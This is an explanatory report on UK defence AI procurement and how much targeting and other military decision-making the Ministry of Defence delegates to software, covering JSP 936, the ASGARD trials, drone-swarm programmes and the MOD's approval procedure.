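# UK defence AI procurement and the delegation of military decisions to AI

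## What it means for military AI to decide

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) is buying artificial intelligence for work that officers and analysts have long done. Different systems sort intelligence, rank targets, draft plans, and steer uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles. As the software takes on more of this work, more choices pass from people to machines, but British policy still requires people to stay in control of the result.

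The main rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936. It describes AI broadly as "machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn to do so from data. This includes software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, tools that draft courses of action for a commander, and language models for personnel work. The directive does not cover public search engines or predictive text on a phone.

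The policy aims for meaningful human control, which means that people remain in control of, and accountable for, what an AI system does. The MOD pursues this through "context-appropriate human involvement", whose form varies with the system and its use. The policy does not specify how much a given piece of software may do before a person intervenes. That depends on which step in a chain of action the software performs and what authority it has there.

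### From sensor to weapon

Military planners often break an attack into three steps: sense, decide and effect. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, uses these steps to explain the digital targeting web, a set of linked systems that the MOD wants to use to connect the sensors and weapons of all its forces. Sensors detect a threat or an opportunity, deciders analyse this information and choose a response, and effectors carry it out. The steps condense the six-phase NATO targeting cycle that British forces already follow, which runs from discovering a threat to executing the response.

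POST gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a warship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and shoots down some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to deal with it. In the other, a ground radar picks up a suspected tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

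People decide in the island example. In the tank example, the software makes part of the decision by picking the weapon, and the example ends before anyone gives an order to fire. POST describes the whole web as decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends and leaves a person to choose and act. Both examples can fit that description. But a "decider" can be a person, a program or a mixture of the two, and the mixed cases need closer analysis.

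### Five degrees of delegation

The degree of delegation is how much the software does. It may analyse, recommend, act once a person approves, act unless a person vetoes, or act within set limits. A hypothetical artillery tool could operate at any of these five levels.

Suppose the tool is used in a brigade headquarters and receives tracks from a ground radar and video from two drones. Five vehicles stand along a tree line. Three are enemy howitzers and one is a supply lorry. The fifth is under a tarpaulin and could be anything, including an ambulance.

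If the tool may only *analyse*, it draws boxes round the vehicles, labels them and gives each a map reference. The officer on duty decides whether the labels are right, whether the law and her orders allow an attack, and which weapon to use. The software still has some influence, because an officer with several screens to watch will look first where there is a box.

If the tool is allowed to *recommend*, it puts the northernmost howitzer at the top of a list and proposes two guns and eight rounds. The officer can accept the suggestion, pick another vehicle or decide not to fire. If she decides to fire, she has to pass the order to the guns herself.

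When the tool has authority to *act on approval*, it adds a button for approving the fire mission it proposes. The officer reads the proposal and presses the button, the software sends aiming data to the guns, and they fire. She still decides whether to fire on this howitzer, but the software has already chosen which guns to use, how many rounds to fire and when. She approves those choices too unless she stops to change them.

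Under *act unless vetoed*, the tool announces the same mission and starts a sixty-second clock. The officer's job is now to catch a mistake in time. If she does not respond, the guns now fire instead of staying idle, even if she is busy on the radio, or if the link to her screen has dropped and the designers did not make the tool stop in that case.

To let the tool *act within set limits*, the commander makes his decisions before any vehicle appears. He marks out a box on the map, four kilometres by three, and allows the tool to fire only at howitzers, between two and four in the morning, with no more than forty rounds and nothing within 500 metres of the village. The tool then finds, selects and fires on targets without anyone approving each strike or looking at the object under the tarpaulin before the shells land. People must still judge in advance what is likely to be inside the box,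 watch for signs that they were wrong, halt the firing if they can, and answer for the result.

Software that analyses or recommends provides decision support. Software that acts unless vetoed, or acts within set limits, makes a delegated decision, which is a choice it makes or carries out under authority that a person gave in advance. Software that acts on approval falls between the two, because a person authorises each strike but not each of its details separately. The two largest changes come in the steps after approval. Moving from approval to veto changes the default from holding fire to firing, and moving from veto to set limits means the person decides about a category of vehicles that nobody has yet seen, rather than about a particular vehicle.

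A real system will often mix degrees. A drone might choose its own route within set limits, recommend targets and fire only on approval. So it makes little sense to assign one degree to a whole system without saying which function it describes. In JSP 936, the MOD requires project teams to analyse how functions are divided between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) uses its own scale, which does not line up with these five. It runs from "human operated" through "operator assistance", "task autonomy" and "conditional autonomy" to "highly autonomous". Under task autonomy, the system carries out pre-set tasks that an operator starts. Under conditional autonomy, the operator selects an action and supervises it in specified conditions. A highly autonomous system makes independent decisions within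 goals that people define. The scale works well enough for a vehicle that does more and more of its own driving. For the artillery tool, it leaves out the most important distinction, which is whether a person must approve a strike or the strike goes ahead unless a person vetoes it.

### Automated or autonomous, digital or robotic

The MOD uses "autonomous" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it often means that no person is involved. In JSP 936, an autonomous system acts on high-level goals from human operators, perceives its surroundings and can decide on a course of action from several alternatives "without depending on human oversight and control", although oversight may still be present. Its overall activity may be predictable while its individual actions are not. An automated system can also run with little human involvement, but it performs only pre-programmed actions.

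Whether a machine is automated or autonomous depends on how it arrives at an action, and this can vary independently of how much authority to act has been delegated to it. An automated version of the artillery tool could act within set limits by following a fixed rule, such as firing at the source of any radar track inside the box that matches the trajectory of a howitzer shell. The tool would be autonomous in the MOD's sense if the commander gave it the goal of suppressing the enemy's artillery and left it to work out which guns to hit and in what order. Nobody approves individual strikes in either case, but the commander has a much better idea of what the automated version will do.

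JSP 936 also divides the wider systems that contain AI into two classes. Robotic and autonomous systems are physical platforms that typically move to achieve an outcome. Digital systems receive, process and store data and pass information to a person or another system. The Ministry of Defence concedes that the line between them is blurred. The artillery tool, for example, is a digital system if it only labels video, but it becomes part of a robotic system when it has a live connection to drones and self-aiming guns.

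The distinction is still useful because the two classes tend to fail differently. A digital system's output is typically not physical, so its errors may be more subtle. The MOD gives the example of a language model whose credible but incorrect answers lead an operator into a poor decision. Similarly, a target list that ranks the wrong vehicle first looks just like a correct one, whereas a drone flying into a hillside is a visible failure.

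### When advice settles the outcome

On paper, a recommendation leaves the decision with a person. Whether it does so in fact depends heavily on time.

Suppose the artillery tool is again limited to recommending targets, and it lists sixty vehicles in a busy hour. To check one properly, the officer replays the footage, looks for a second source and compares the location with a list of protected sites. If that takes five minutes, she can check twelve vehicles, and the tool's ranking determines which twelve she sees first. She can leave the other forty-eight alone, perhaps letting enemy guns keep firing at her own side, or approve them on the basis of the tool's recommendation alone. If she approves them, the software has determined forty-eight outcomes without having the authority to do so. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make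 this worse, but the lack of time is enough to cause it.

The Ministry of Defence foresaw this pressure. In its 2022 strategy, it expected new technologies to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to require responses at machine speed. JSP 936 contains a partial remedy. Where AI gives an operator "advice" (the quotation marks are the MOD's), teams should identify the operator's other sources of information and where those come from, to understand how much influence the AI exerts. They should then include that influence in the risk analysis for the whole system. This is a sensible test, and the artillery officer with no second source would fail it. But both instructions use "should", which the directive defines as recommended good practice, rather than "must", which would make them compulsory.

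A software recommendation can still leave the decision to people. A planning staff with a day and its own maps can check a software-drafted plan line by line. Someone who has ten minutes and good imagery to decide on a veto may even have more control than someone who has to press an approval button every five seconds. The degree of delegation describes the formal arrangement, but people's actual control depends on how much time, information and confidence they have to disagree.

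Any assessment of a system has to establish three separate facts: what it can do, what its users are allowed to let it do, and what they do with it in practice. The artillery tool might be able to fire within set limits but be allowed only to recommend, while its users approve its recommendations so routinely that they work as orders. An official statement that a human makes the decision usually concerns permission, so it may be true and still reveal little about practice.

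### What is old and what is new

Armed forces handed some decisions to machines long before today's AI. Warships carry close-in guns such as Phalanx, a radar-directed cannon that shoots at incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact. Once the crew enables its automatic mode, the gun can search, track and fire without anyone approving the shot, because a sailor would be too slow. Under the wording of JSP 936, it looks automated rather than autonomous, since it applies rules engineers wrote beforehand to a narrow class of fast objects closing on a ship.

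POST reports that the UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference. The use of Phalanx on Royal Navy ships is consistent with that statement only under particular definitions of "autonomous", "lethal" and "human interference", since the crew's part is to switch the gun on.

The first change since those guns entered service is that software now learns much of its behaviour from data. An engineer can read the rules an older gun follows, but the MOD accepts in JSP 936 that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, even for people who understand how the system works in general. The MOD argues that performance matters more than explanation, and that testing can establish the level of risk. This argument holds only as far as the tests resemble actual use. JSP 936 warns that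 AI is not reliable outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and may still make errors inside it.

The tasks have also widened. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the then Defence Secretary John Healey and the department's most senior officers and officials, set out four areas for a new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce: fusing intelligence, making sense of the electromagnetic environment, automating parts of planning, and fielding swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. A planning tool has a broader influence than a close-in gun, which makes the same kind of decision many times a minute, because the tool helps determine which questions a headquarters considers.

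Drone swarms tend to leave more decisions to AI, because one person cannot steer dozens of drones by hand. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* describes swarms that "identify threats and targets and reach decisions, always with appropriate human involvement". "Reach decisions" suggests a larger role for AI than decision support. "Appropriate human involvement" could mean that a person approves each strike or only that a person sets limits an hour earlier.

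General-purpose models are the most recent change. The June 2026 letter commits the MOD to aim to make frontier models, the most capable AI systems on the market, available as soon as possible at all levels of secrecy. The same model can summarise an intelligence report and draft a fire plan. Its makers did not build it for either job, so its operational design domain is hard to define. A user can move it from analysing to recommending by typing a different request, whereas with the artillery tool someone had to install the button.

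### Who is who in British defence AI

Several bodies inside the MOD share the work, and a reorganisation that began in 2025 has changed many of their names.

The National Armaments Director Group, led by Rupert Pearce, is the part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) that develops, buys and supports equipment and runs the defence estate. It dates from March 2025. The MOD's *National Armaments Director Group* lists nine component organisations, including National Armaments Digital and Data, formerly Defence Digital.

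The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's in-house science organisation, is part of the group. It employs about 4,800 people, mostly scientists, engineers and analysts, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*.

UK Defence Innovation, also in the group, is meant to find promising technology, much of it from civilian firms, and move it quickly towards the front line. It launched on 1 July 2025, absorbing the Defence and Security Accelerator. *A new era for defence innovation* (UK Defence Innovation, 2025) set July 2026 as the date for full operation.

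The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which began work in 2022, gives technical direction on AI, provides common services and develops its own projects. The Ministry of Defence (2025) places it in the digital part of the National Armaments Director Group. The ministry's August 2026 announcement *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* calls it "the MOD's centre for AI delivery".

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy, including on ethics. JSP 936 tells staff to consult the unit about policy and the DAIC about technical matters. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy had already divided the work in much the same way. Both documents predate the reorganisation, so the unit's current name and position are less certain than those of the other bodies.

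The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, by contrast, reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The unit charged with getting AI to the front line fastest is therefore under the commander whose forces will use it.

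## Where British forces are handing decisions to software

The MOD wants the Digital Targeting Web to serve all the armed forces, but much of it does not exist yet. The Army's contribution, a targeting network called ASGARD, is further along. Soldiers have used versions of it in Estonia, London and Kenya, and enough is public to trace how the software handles a target, from a drone's camera to a strike.

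According to POST, the web depends on the Digital Backbone, a separate and delayed MOD programme for shared networks, cloud computing and data. The Army contributes ASGARD, the Royal Navy contributes the Maritime Fighting Web to connect its crewed and uncrewed vessels, and the RAF contributes NEXUS, which passes information directly between aircraft and ground units. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes getting the MOD's scattered digital systems to work together for at least one job as a second purpose, arguably as important as faster targeting.

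POST's diagram of the web, taken from the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, labels the middle element "deciders". In POST's island example people fill that role, but in its tank example the software picks the weapon. Finding out who decides in practice requires looking at a working system.

### From a drone's camera to a strike

Before ASGARD, a target that infantry or tanks could not shoot at directly went up the chain of command to a headquarters. The commander set priorities there, an artillery officer advised on what the guns could do, and a legal adviser considered the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians. Another team, the Joint Air Ground Integration Centre, planned the strike around friendly aircraft. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes staff swivelling their chairs to tell one another what was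 on their screens. The Army launched ASGARD in October 2024 to automate as much of this process as possible. It awarded contracts in January 2025 and had a prototype in the field by May.

The prototype combined products from several companies. A reconnaissance drone filmed the ground, and Altra, software from the defence company Helsing, picked out targets in the video. Altra described each target in a "cursor-on-target" message, a common format that lets different systems share what and where an object is. The message passed through the Android phones that soldiers carry as digital maps and into Anduril's network, Lattice, which distributed it to the other programs.

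One of those programs was Sitaware, a command system the Army already used. It showed the commander the situation and supported decisions about what to attack and how. The target then went to PRIISM, a digital version of the Joint Air Ground Integration Centre, for legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and the choice of a weapon. Finally, a call for fire went either to the artillery's fire control system or to Altra Strike, Helsing's software for sending its HX-2 strike drone against a specific target.

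If Altra wrongly labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, the later programs will estimate damage and choose a weapon for a rocket launcher. Even if those programs work correctly, they can help destroy the wrong vehicle unless someone goes back to the video.

Public accounts differ on when a person decides. Calibre Defence says the commander uses Sitaware to choose a target, and PRIISM then works out the weapon and the likely damage. *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) gives the sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect, with AI ranking targets and suggesting weapons before the decision. Both may simplify a process that goes back and forth. The order matters because an officer who decides after seeing the damage estimate can call off the strike because of it. If the officer decides before PRIISM runs, that would take a second decision, which Calibre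 Defence does not mention.

It is also unclear how much of the legal review PRIISM carries out. It might gather the facts for a lawyer, or it might compare the proposed strike with stored rules and return an answer. The software has not replaced the whole team it imitates. The British Army's *Deep Underground* describes an Army major who, a year after the Estonian trial, was still in charge of a Joint Air Ground Integration Centre and was testing new software to speed up its work.

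The prototype therefore mixed three degrees of delegation. Altra analysed video, and the software that ranked targets and matched them to weapons made recommendations. Sending the fire mission to the guns or the drone counted as action on approval, provided a person had already confirmed the strike. Officials told journalists in July 2025 that there was a human in the loop.

*UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against military drones, quotes a report in The i Paper that ASGARD is "technically capable of running without human oversight". Insiders reportedly did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. If this is right, the Army requires human approval as a matter of policy and could relax that requirement without building a new system. However, the claim comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources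 and does not specify which functions could run without oversight.

The MOD's contract language also goes beyond "decision support". In its tender for the Digital Decision Accelerators framework, the main route for buying ASGARD software, the MOD asks for "decision-support and decision-making software", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* (2026). This wording shows what the MOD is prepared to buy, but it is not evidence that soldiers have software that makes decisions about attacks.

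### Trials in Estonia, London and Kenya

The Estonian trial took place during Exercise Hedgehog in May 2025, when more than 3,000 British soldiers and thousands of troops from 12 other NATO countries practised defending Estonia against a Russian attack. Britain's 4th Light Brigade used ASGARD as part of the Estonian Division, and an Army officer told reporters that French and Estonian forces had used it too. ASGARD did not appear in the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) first accounts of the exercise. The British Army unveiled it that July at a showcase for allies and companies in London, and promoted it again at the DSEI arms fair in a speech the MOD published as *Speech at DSEI by Deputy Chief of the General Staff*.

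A year after Hedgehog, the Army tried ASGARD in a much larger headquarters, that of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, a British-led NATO formation that would command around 100,000 people in a war. For Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, up to 500 of its staff worked on disused platforms at Charing Cross Underground station and fought a fictional war set in 2030. They processed more than ten terabytes of data a day and were linked to troops on exercise in Estonia.

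Staff in the tunnels used ASGARD Decide, a part of the system that brings together data from several terminals and uses AI to sort and analyse it. *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), an article in the Army's magazine, Soldier, gives the example of an intelligence analyst who uses it to reduce 1,000 images of important enemy targets to "the 20 that matter". Other staff could use it to time missile strikes alongside electronic warfare or to assess the damage after an attack.

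Sorting images is analysis, the lowest degree of delegation, but it can determine which images an analyst sees. She can check the 20 that the software keeps. If it wrongly discards a picture of a missile launcher, she may never find out, because the tool is meant to save her from looking at the other 980. Soldier gives no figure for how often this happens.

The Kenyan trial, Exercise Haraka Storm, came later in 2026 and added ground robots. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports, based on the company's account, that two GEREON vehicles from ARX Robotics identified targets and sent them to ASGARD. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* adds that earlier British trials had shown how ground robots could direct strike drones such as the HX-2 to a target. If a robot finds the target and a drone strikes it, approval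 may be the only step in the chain that a human still carries out.

Those involved have made several different claims about the speed of all this.

| Occasion | Claimed change | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement after Hedgehog, July 2025 | Seeing, deciding and striking: from hours to minutes | General Sir Roly Walker, head of the Army, quoted by the British Army |
| Press briefing, July 2025 | Digital targeting chain: from "hours or even days" to "seconds or minutes" | A senior Army officer, quoted by Rozouvan |
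| DSEI speech, 2025 | Kill chain: from hours to seconds | The Army's deputy head, in a speech published by the Ministry of Defence |
| Haraka Storm, 2026 | Sense, decide and effect: ten times faster | ARX Robotics, quoted by West |

All of these figures come from the Army or a supplier, and none comes with a published measurement. In a testimonial that the Army used in its publicity, the Estonian Division's commander, Major General Indrek Sirel, said that elements of ASGARD had made his division more efficient and more lethal, but he gave no numbers.

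The Army's announcement does not state when timing starts and stops, or how long the same brigade took without ASGARD. It also omits how many targets the software found, missed or misidentified, and how often officers rejected its suggestions. "Minutes" and "seconds" could both be true if they refer to different parts of the process. ARX's claim of a tenfold improvement is also hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. If ASGARD already worked in minutes, the improvement would bring it down to seconds. If the comparison was with a soldier reporting by voice over the radio, much of the gain might come from having a data link at all.

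Walker also said that ASGARD "helps double our lethality", which is even harder to assess. ASGARD included a new weapon, the DART 250 one-way attack drone, which has three times the range of the Army's existing ground-launched rockets. Any increase in lethality could therefore be only partly due to the software.

Calibre Defence raised two further doubts. Finding targets faster achieves little if the Army lacks the ammunition to hit them, and each stage of ASGARD depends on radio links that Russia is good at jamming. In *Chief of the General Staff*, a speech to a land warfare conference in June, Walker (2026) said the Army had since received £100 million worth of new radios. More capacity would help with the volume of data, but Walker did not say how the system performs under jamming. He more or less agreed with the critics about ammunition, saying that the number of targets the corps could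 now attack was "limited only by the munitions that are available".

In the same speech, Walker said that a corps could now complete a planning cycle in one hour instead of 72, and could attack ten times as many targets a day as the 24 it used to. His evidence was apparently Arrcade Strike, a command post exercise. This kind of exercise trains a headquarters while much of the fighting is simulated, so it can show that staff produced a plan in an hour, but it is much harder to find out whether the plan would have worked.

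Going from 24 targets a day to 240 means handling one every six minutes, day and night, instead of one an hour. Several teams can work at once, so each decision can take longer than six minutes. But if the headquarters keeps the same number of people on this work, the staff time available for each target falls by nine-tenths.

Walker also described ASGARD as the basis for a headquarters that uses agentic AI and in which people "increasingly get to say yes or no". Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. On this description, officers who once worked out the options themselves would approve or reject what the software has prepared. That is closer to action on approval than to decision support, POST's term for the wider web. Walker was partly describing an ambition, and "increasingly" does not show how many decisions are already made this way.

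### The 2026 and 2027 deadlines

The government promised a "minimum viable product" of the Digital Targeting Web (a first version with just enough in it to be useful) in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has since answered several written questions about both dates.

Weeks before 2026 began, the MOD was still working out what the first version of the web would contain, according to Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*. A day earlier, in another answer titled *Military Intelligence* (2025), he had said that the department had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment since mid-June, only some short-term ones for help with planning. By 5 January the MOD had an outline, and Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, expected the first version to consist of "the digitisation of selected targeting processes". The MOD could arguably meet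 this modest target by putting a few existing steps on a shared system, without linking any new sensor to a weapon. In April an MP asked which month the first version would arrive, and Pollard (2026), in *Navy*, replied only that it would be in 2026.

By late November 2026 the MOD does not appear to have announced that the first version was ready. RUSI's paper from that month says the web has made significant progress, including in technical integration, and has "strong foundations". It repeats the 2026 commitment but does not report that the MOD has met it. Walker's statement in June that the corps headquarters was using ASGARD Decide "in its MVP profile" referred to the minimum version of an Army system, not to the web, which is supposed to connect all the services.

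The 2027 date officially stands. In January 2026 Pollard said that the MOD was "progressing plans" to meet it and was setting up a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate the work. On the same day he declined to give a date for "full" implementation, because the web would have to keep changing to stay competitive. That is a good reason, but without a published list of what must work by the end of 2027, the MOD could call almost any result a success.

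RUSI's November paper, *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, similarly warns that "a dearth of outcome metrics", along with organisational and funding problems, could make the delivery targets "more aspirational than assured". It recommends that the MOD publish the web's architecture and standards, and test the web in exercises of realistic size.

The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 adds £740 million for the web up to 2030, according to *DefTech and the DIP*, an analysis by the technology trade body techUK. The plan mentions areas such as targeting and image analysis, but techUK notes that it does not specify what the MOD will build in them.

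### Commandos, swarms and uncrewed fleets

Less has been published about other British programmes than about ASGARD, and most of it describes plans. In November 2026 the MOD announced a multi-million-pound deal to supply UK Commando Force, the Royal Marines' amphibious force, with Cobalt, software from the British company Arondite. Cobalt is supposed to bring together all of the force's sensors, autonomous platforms and data feeds. According to the MOD's announcement, *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite*, the Navy "will deploy" the software and Norwegian units will later have the chance to test it. The announcement does not describe a trial or give any results.

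The MOD says that Cobalt will help commandos make decisions faster, which is decision support. But it also calls Cobalt "mission orchestration software", and orchestration could involve more than advice. If a sensor on a beach picks up movement, Cobalt might show the nearest drone on a map, suggest sending it to look, or send it without asking. The last would be a delegated decision, though a much less serious one than sending a drone to attack. The MOD has not said which instructions Cobalt can give a drone without a person's approval, so there is no basis yet for placing Cobalt above "recommend".

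The drone-swarm competition that the MOD opened in September 2026, run by its Taskforce RAID, aims at higher degrees of delegation. Up to 12 British companies will get access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian database of daylight and thermal drone images, to develop AI models. The database contains more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and Shahed attack drones.

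The Ministry of Defence asks for proposals in one or more of four areas, which involve different amounts of delegation. In "autonomous target recognition", models detect, classify, prioritise and track objects, so they analyse and perhaps recommend. "Collaborative sensing" combines what several drones see, which is also analysis. "Distributed decision-making" lets drones change their routes, priorities and behaviour without a single point of control, and "adaptive mission execution" lets them coordinate when communications are limited. In the last two areas, the drones would act within set limits, at least in how they move and divide up the work.

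They might also choose what to attack, depending on what "priorities" covers. It could mean which field to search first, or which vehicle to hit first. The MOD promises that swarms will always have "appropriate human involvement", and it could require a person to approve each strike. But it also wants models that keep a swarm working when communications are poor, and a drone that has lost its link cannot receive approval. It can wait, turn back, or attack under authority given before the link failed. The MOD has not said which of these it would allow.

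The data also has limits. Millions of detections of military objects can train a model to recognise a tank from above, but the model also needs plenty of examples of buses and ambulances to avoid mistaking them for targets. The MOD's list, which is only illustrative, mentions none. The MOD also has submarine hunting in the North Atlantic in mind for swarms, and aerial pictures of Ukraine won't be much help with that.

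The government has published more about its larger uncrewed ships and aircraft than about which decisions they may make. The investment plan promises a "hybrid navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels, uncrewed aircraft to fly with the future Tempest fighter and with Apache helicopters, and a new programme of ground vehicles (techUK, 2026). In November the MOD announced £90 million for drones, sensors and AI systems to protect undersea cables and find Russian submarines. None of this shows whether an uncrewed aircraft may choose its own target or needs approval from the pilot of the crewed aircraft flying with it.

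Response times roughly indicate how much a person could be involved in a decision. Walker wants many more remote and autonomous systems on NATO's eastern flank within a year, coordinated by ASGARD and ready to strike within 30 minutes. That is enough time for an officer to review the evidence and approve an attack. Ballistic missile defence allows much less time, and UK Defence Journal's *UK to link missile warning into digital targeting network* reports that Pollard has linked early warning of these missiles to the Digital Targeting Web. A warning only provides information, but the less time it gives, the stronger the case for letting software choose the response, as it already does once a warship switches on its close-in guns.

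### The argument about faster targeting

Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, argued in June 2026 that warfare is "at its core competitive" and that the side that adopts technology faster "will win" (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). He drew on John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who studied how smaller forces had beaten larger ones. Boyd argued that the winners acted and changed course faster than their opponents could adapt. Knighton believes AI can accelerate military decisions "to machine speed" and remove many of the biases in human judgement.

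Knighton gave the example of Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences in the days before Russia's 2022 invasion. He suggested that if Russia had had an AI tool like the one the United States has used in its campaign against Iran, it might have found those defences and changed the course of the war. Nobody can test this claim, but it illustrates that a slow search can do as much harm as a slow decision. At Charing Cross, an ASGARD adviser made the same point to Soldier magazine, saying that if the enemy needs five minutes to find and kill British soldiers, those soldiers have to find and kill the enemy in four.

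Speed can also make an attack more accurate. If a drone spots a rocket launcher in a farmyard at noon, a strike at five past twelve is more likely to hit the launcher than one at three o'clock, when the launcher may have left and the farmer may have come home.

But as Knighton pointed out, Boyd's winners relied on deception as well as speed. An enemy who learns to fool Altra with decoys could get the British Army to waste its missiles very quickly.

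The campaign group Drone Wars UK argues that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and will inevitably kill more civilians. It says that AI makes mistakes because of biased training data, and that people under time pressure end up approving whatever the machine proposes. The group accepts that ASGARD may be able to find tanks on an open plain during an exercise, but says most wars take place in complicated urban areas, where it is much harder to tell a military target from a civilian one.

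The worry is reasonable, although "inevitably" goes too far. Suppose 2 per cent of a corps's strikes hit the wrong target. At 24 strikes a day, it makes about one such mistake every two days. At 240, it makes nearly five a day. To avoid making more mistakes at the faster pace, the corps would have to cut its error rate to 0.2 per cent. Better sensors or fresher information might achieve that, and a quicker victory might save lives in other ways. But neither the Army nor its critics have published figures for ASGARD's errors.

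Both sides also point to the American campaign in Iran. Knighton cited it as proof that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, already allow forces to find and attack targets faster. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a girls' school where at least 165 people died. The evidence does not show that AI selected the school. Amnesty International and The New York Times suggested that the Americans had relied on outdated information, since the site had been part of a naval compound until 2016. If so, speed still mattered, because with 1,000 targets in a day, people had less time to notice that one record was outdated.

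The MOD answers such criticism with its general policy, which is that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The policy does rule out removing people entirely, but it does not specify how much time a person must have for each target, which is what worries the campaigners. Computer Weekly asked the MOD what it was doing to stop AI leading to more civilian casualties, and received no response.

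The effect of faster software on attacks depends on how the armed forces use the time it saves. Walker said in a speech that planning a corps operation now took one hour instead of 72, and joked that he did not know what the staff would do with the other 71. If they used some of that time to check targets, attacks might become more careful. But he also announced a tenfold increase in targets in the same speech, which suggests that the Army would rather use the time for more strikes.

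## How the Ministry of Defence approves delegated decisions

MOD staff use a procedure in JSP 936, which builds on a 2022 policy, to decide what "context-appropriate human involvement" requires for a particular weapon, because the phrase sets no specific limit by itself. They would have to follow this procedure before changing a tool that recommends targets into one that fires at them unless an officer objects.

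### What counts as human involvement

The policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022), contains five ethical principles for all the MOD's AI, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life.
- Responsibility: it must be clear which people answer for the system and how they control it.
- Understanding: the people who deal with the system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
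- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act to reduce the risk of unexpected bias or harm.
- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

None of these prohibits a particular kind of weapon. The MOD requires human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets, but this can be either real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". An officer who watches each fire mission would meet the requirement, and a commander who draws a box on a map and leaves the artillery tool to fire inside it could meet it too. So in principle the policy allows even the highest of the five degrees of delegation.

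The MOD argues that constant supervision can make a weapon useless. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. But the MOD denies that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and its default is human-machine teaming, in which people and software share the work.

The government explained the phrase further in its February 2024 reply to a House of Lords committee, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024). The context includes a system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its own behaviour. A battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Human involvement means that authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit the system, whether before, during or after its use.

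By this account, an engineer who limits the artillery tool's range two years before a war is providing human involvement. A limit set without time pressure may prevent more harm than an officer with sixty seconds to think, but the engineer will never see individual targets such as the vehicle under the tarpaulin. The government does not specify how far involvement at one stage can make up for its absence at another.

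*Principles into Practice*, part of a training site made with the MOD's science laboratory, Dstl, warns that the phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous unless the speaker defines the loop, which could be anything from high-level strategy to a real-time task. For example, a commander who approves an operation is in the loop for that operation, even if nobody approves its individual strikes.

### From first idea to approval

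Under JSP 936, the project team starts an ethical risk assessment as soon as anyone identifies a possible use for AI. The assessment covers the five principles and the harm the system might do. The team must repeat it if later changes to the system's scope or outputs alter the overall risk.

The team has to identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. The Ministry of Defence gives the team a broad set of considerations, from physical safety to food and cultural heritage. A weapon's intended military effect does not count as a harm in this assessment, but the team should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage.

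If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must analyse the impact of all of them. For example, if the artillery tool can both recommend and fire, the team must analyse the firing mode even if the brigade says it will never use that mode.

The team next analyses the allocation of functions, meaning which jobs the software does and which ones people do. The analysis must again cover every mode, and it must show that there is no "accountability gap", so that people remain in control of the system's effects and answerable for them. The team must also provide a statement of where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible in every agreed context of use. If the context changes, someone must re-examine both.

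The team then gives each use of AI an overall risk rating, based on how severe and how likely the possible harm is. The rating determines who must approve the use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
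| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

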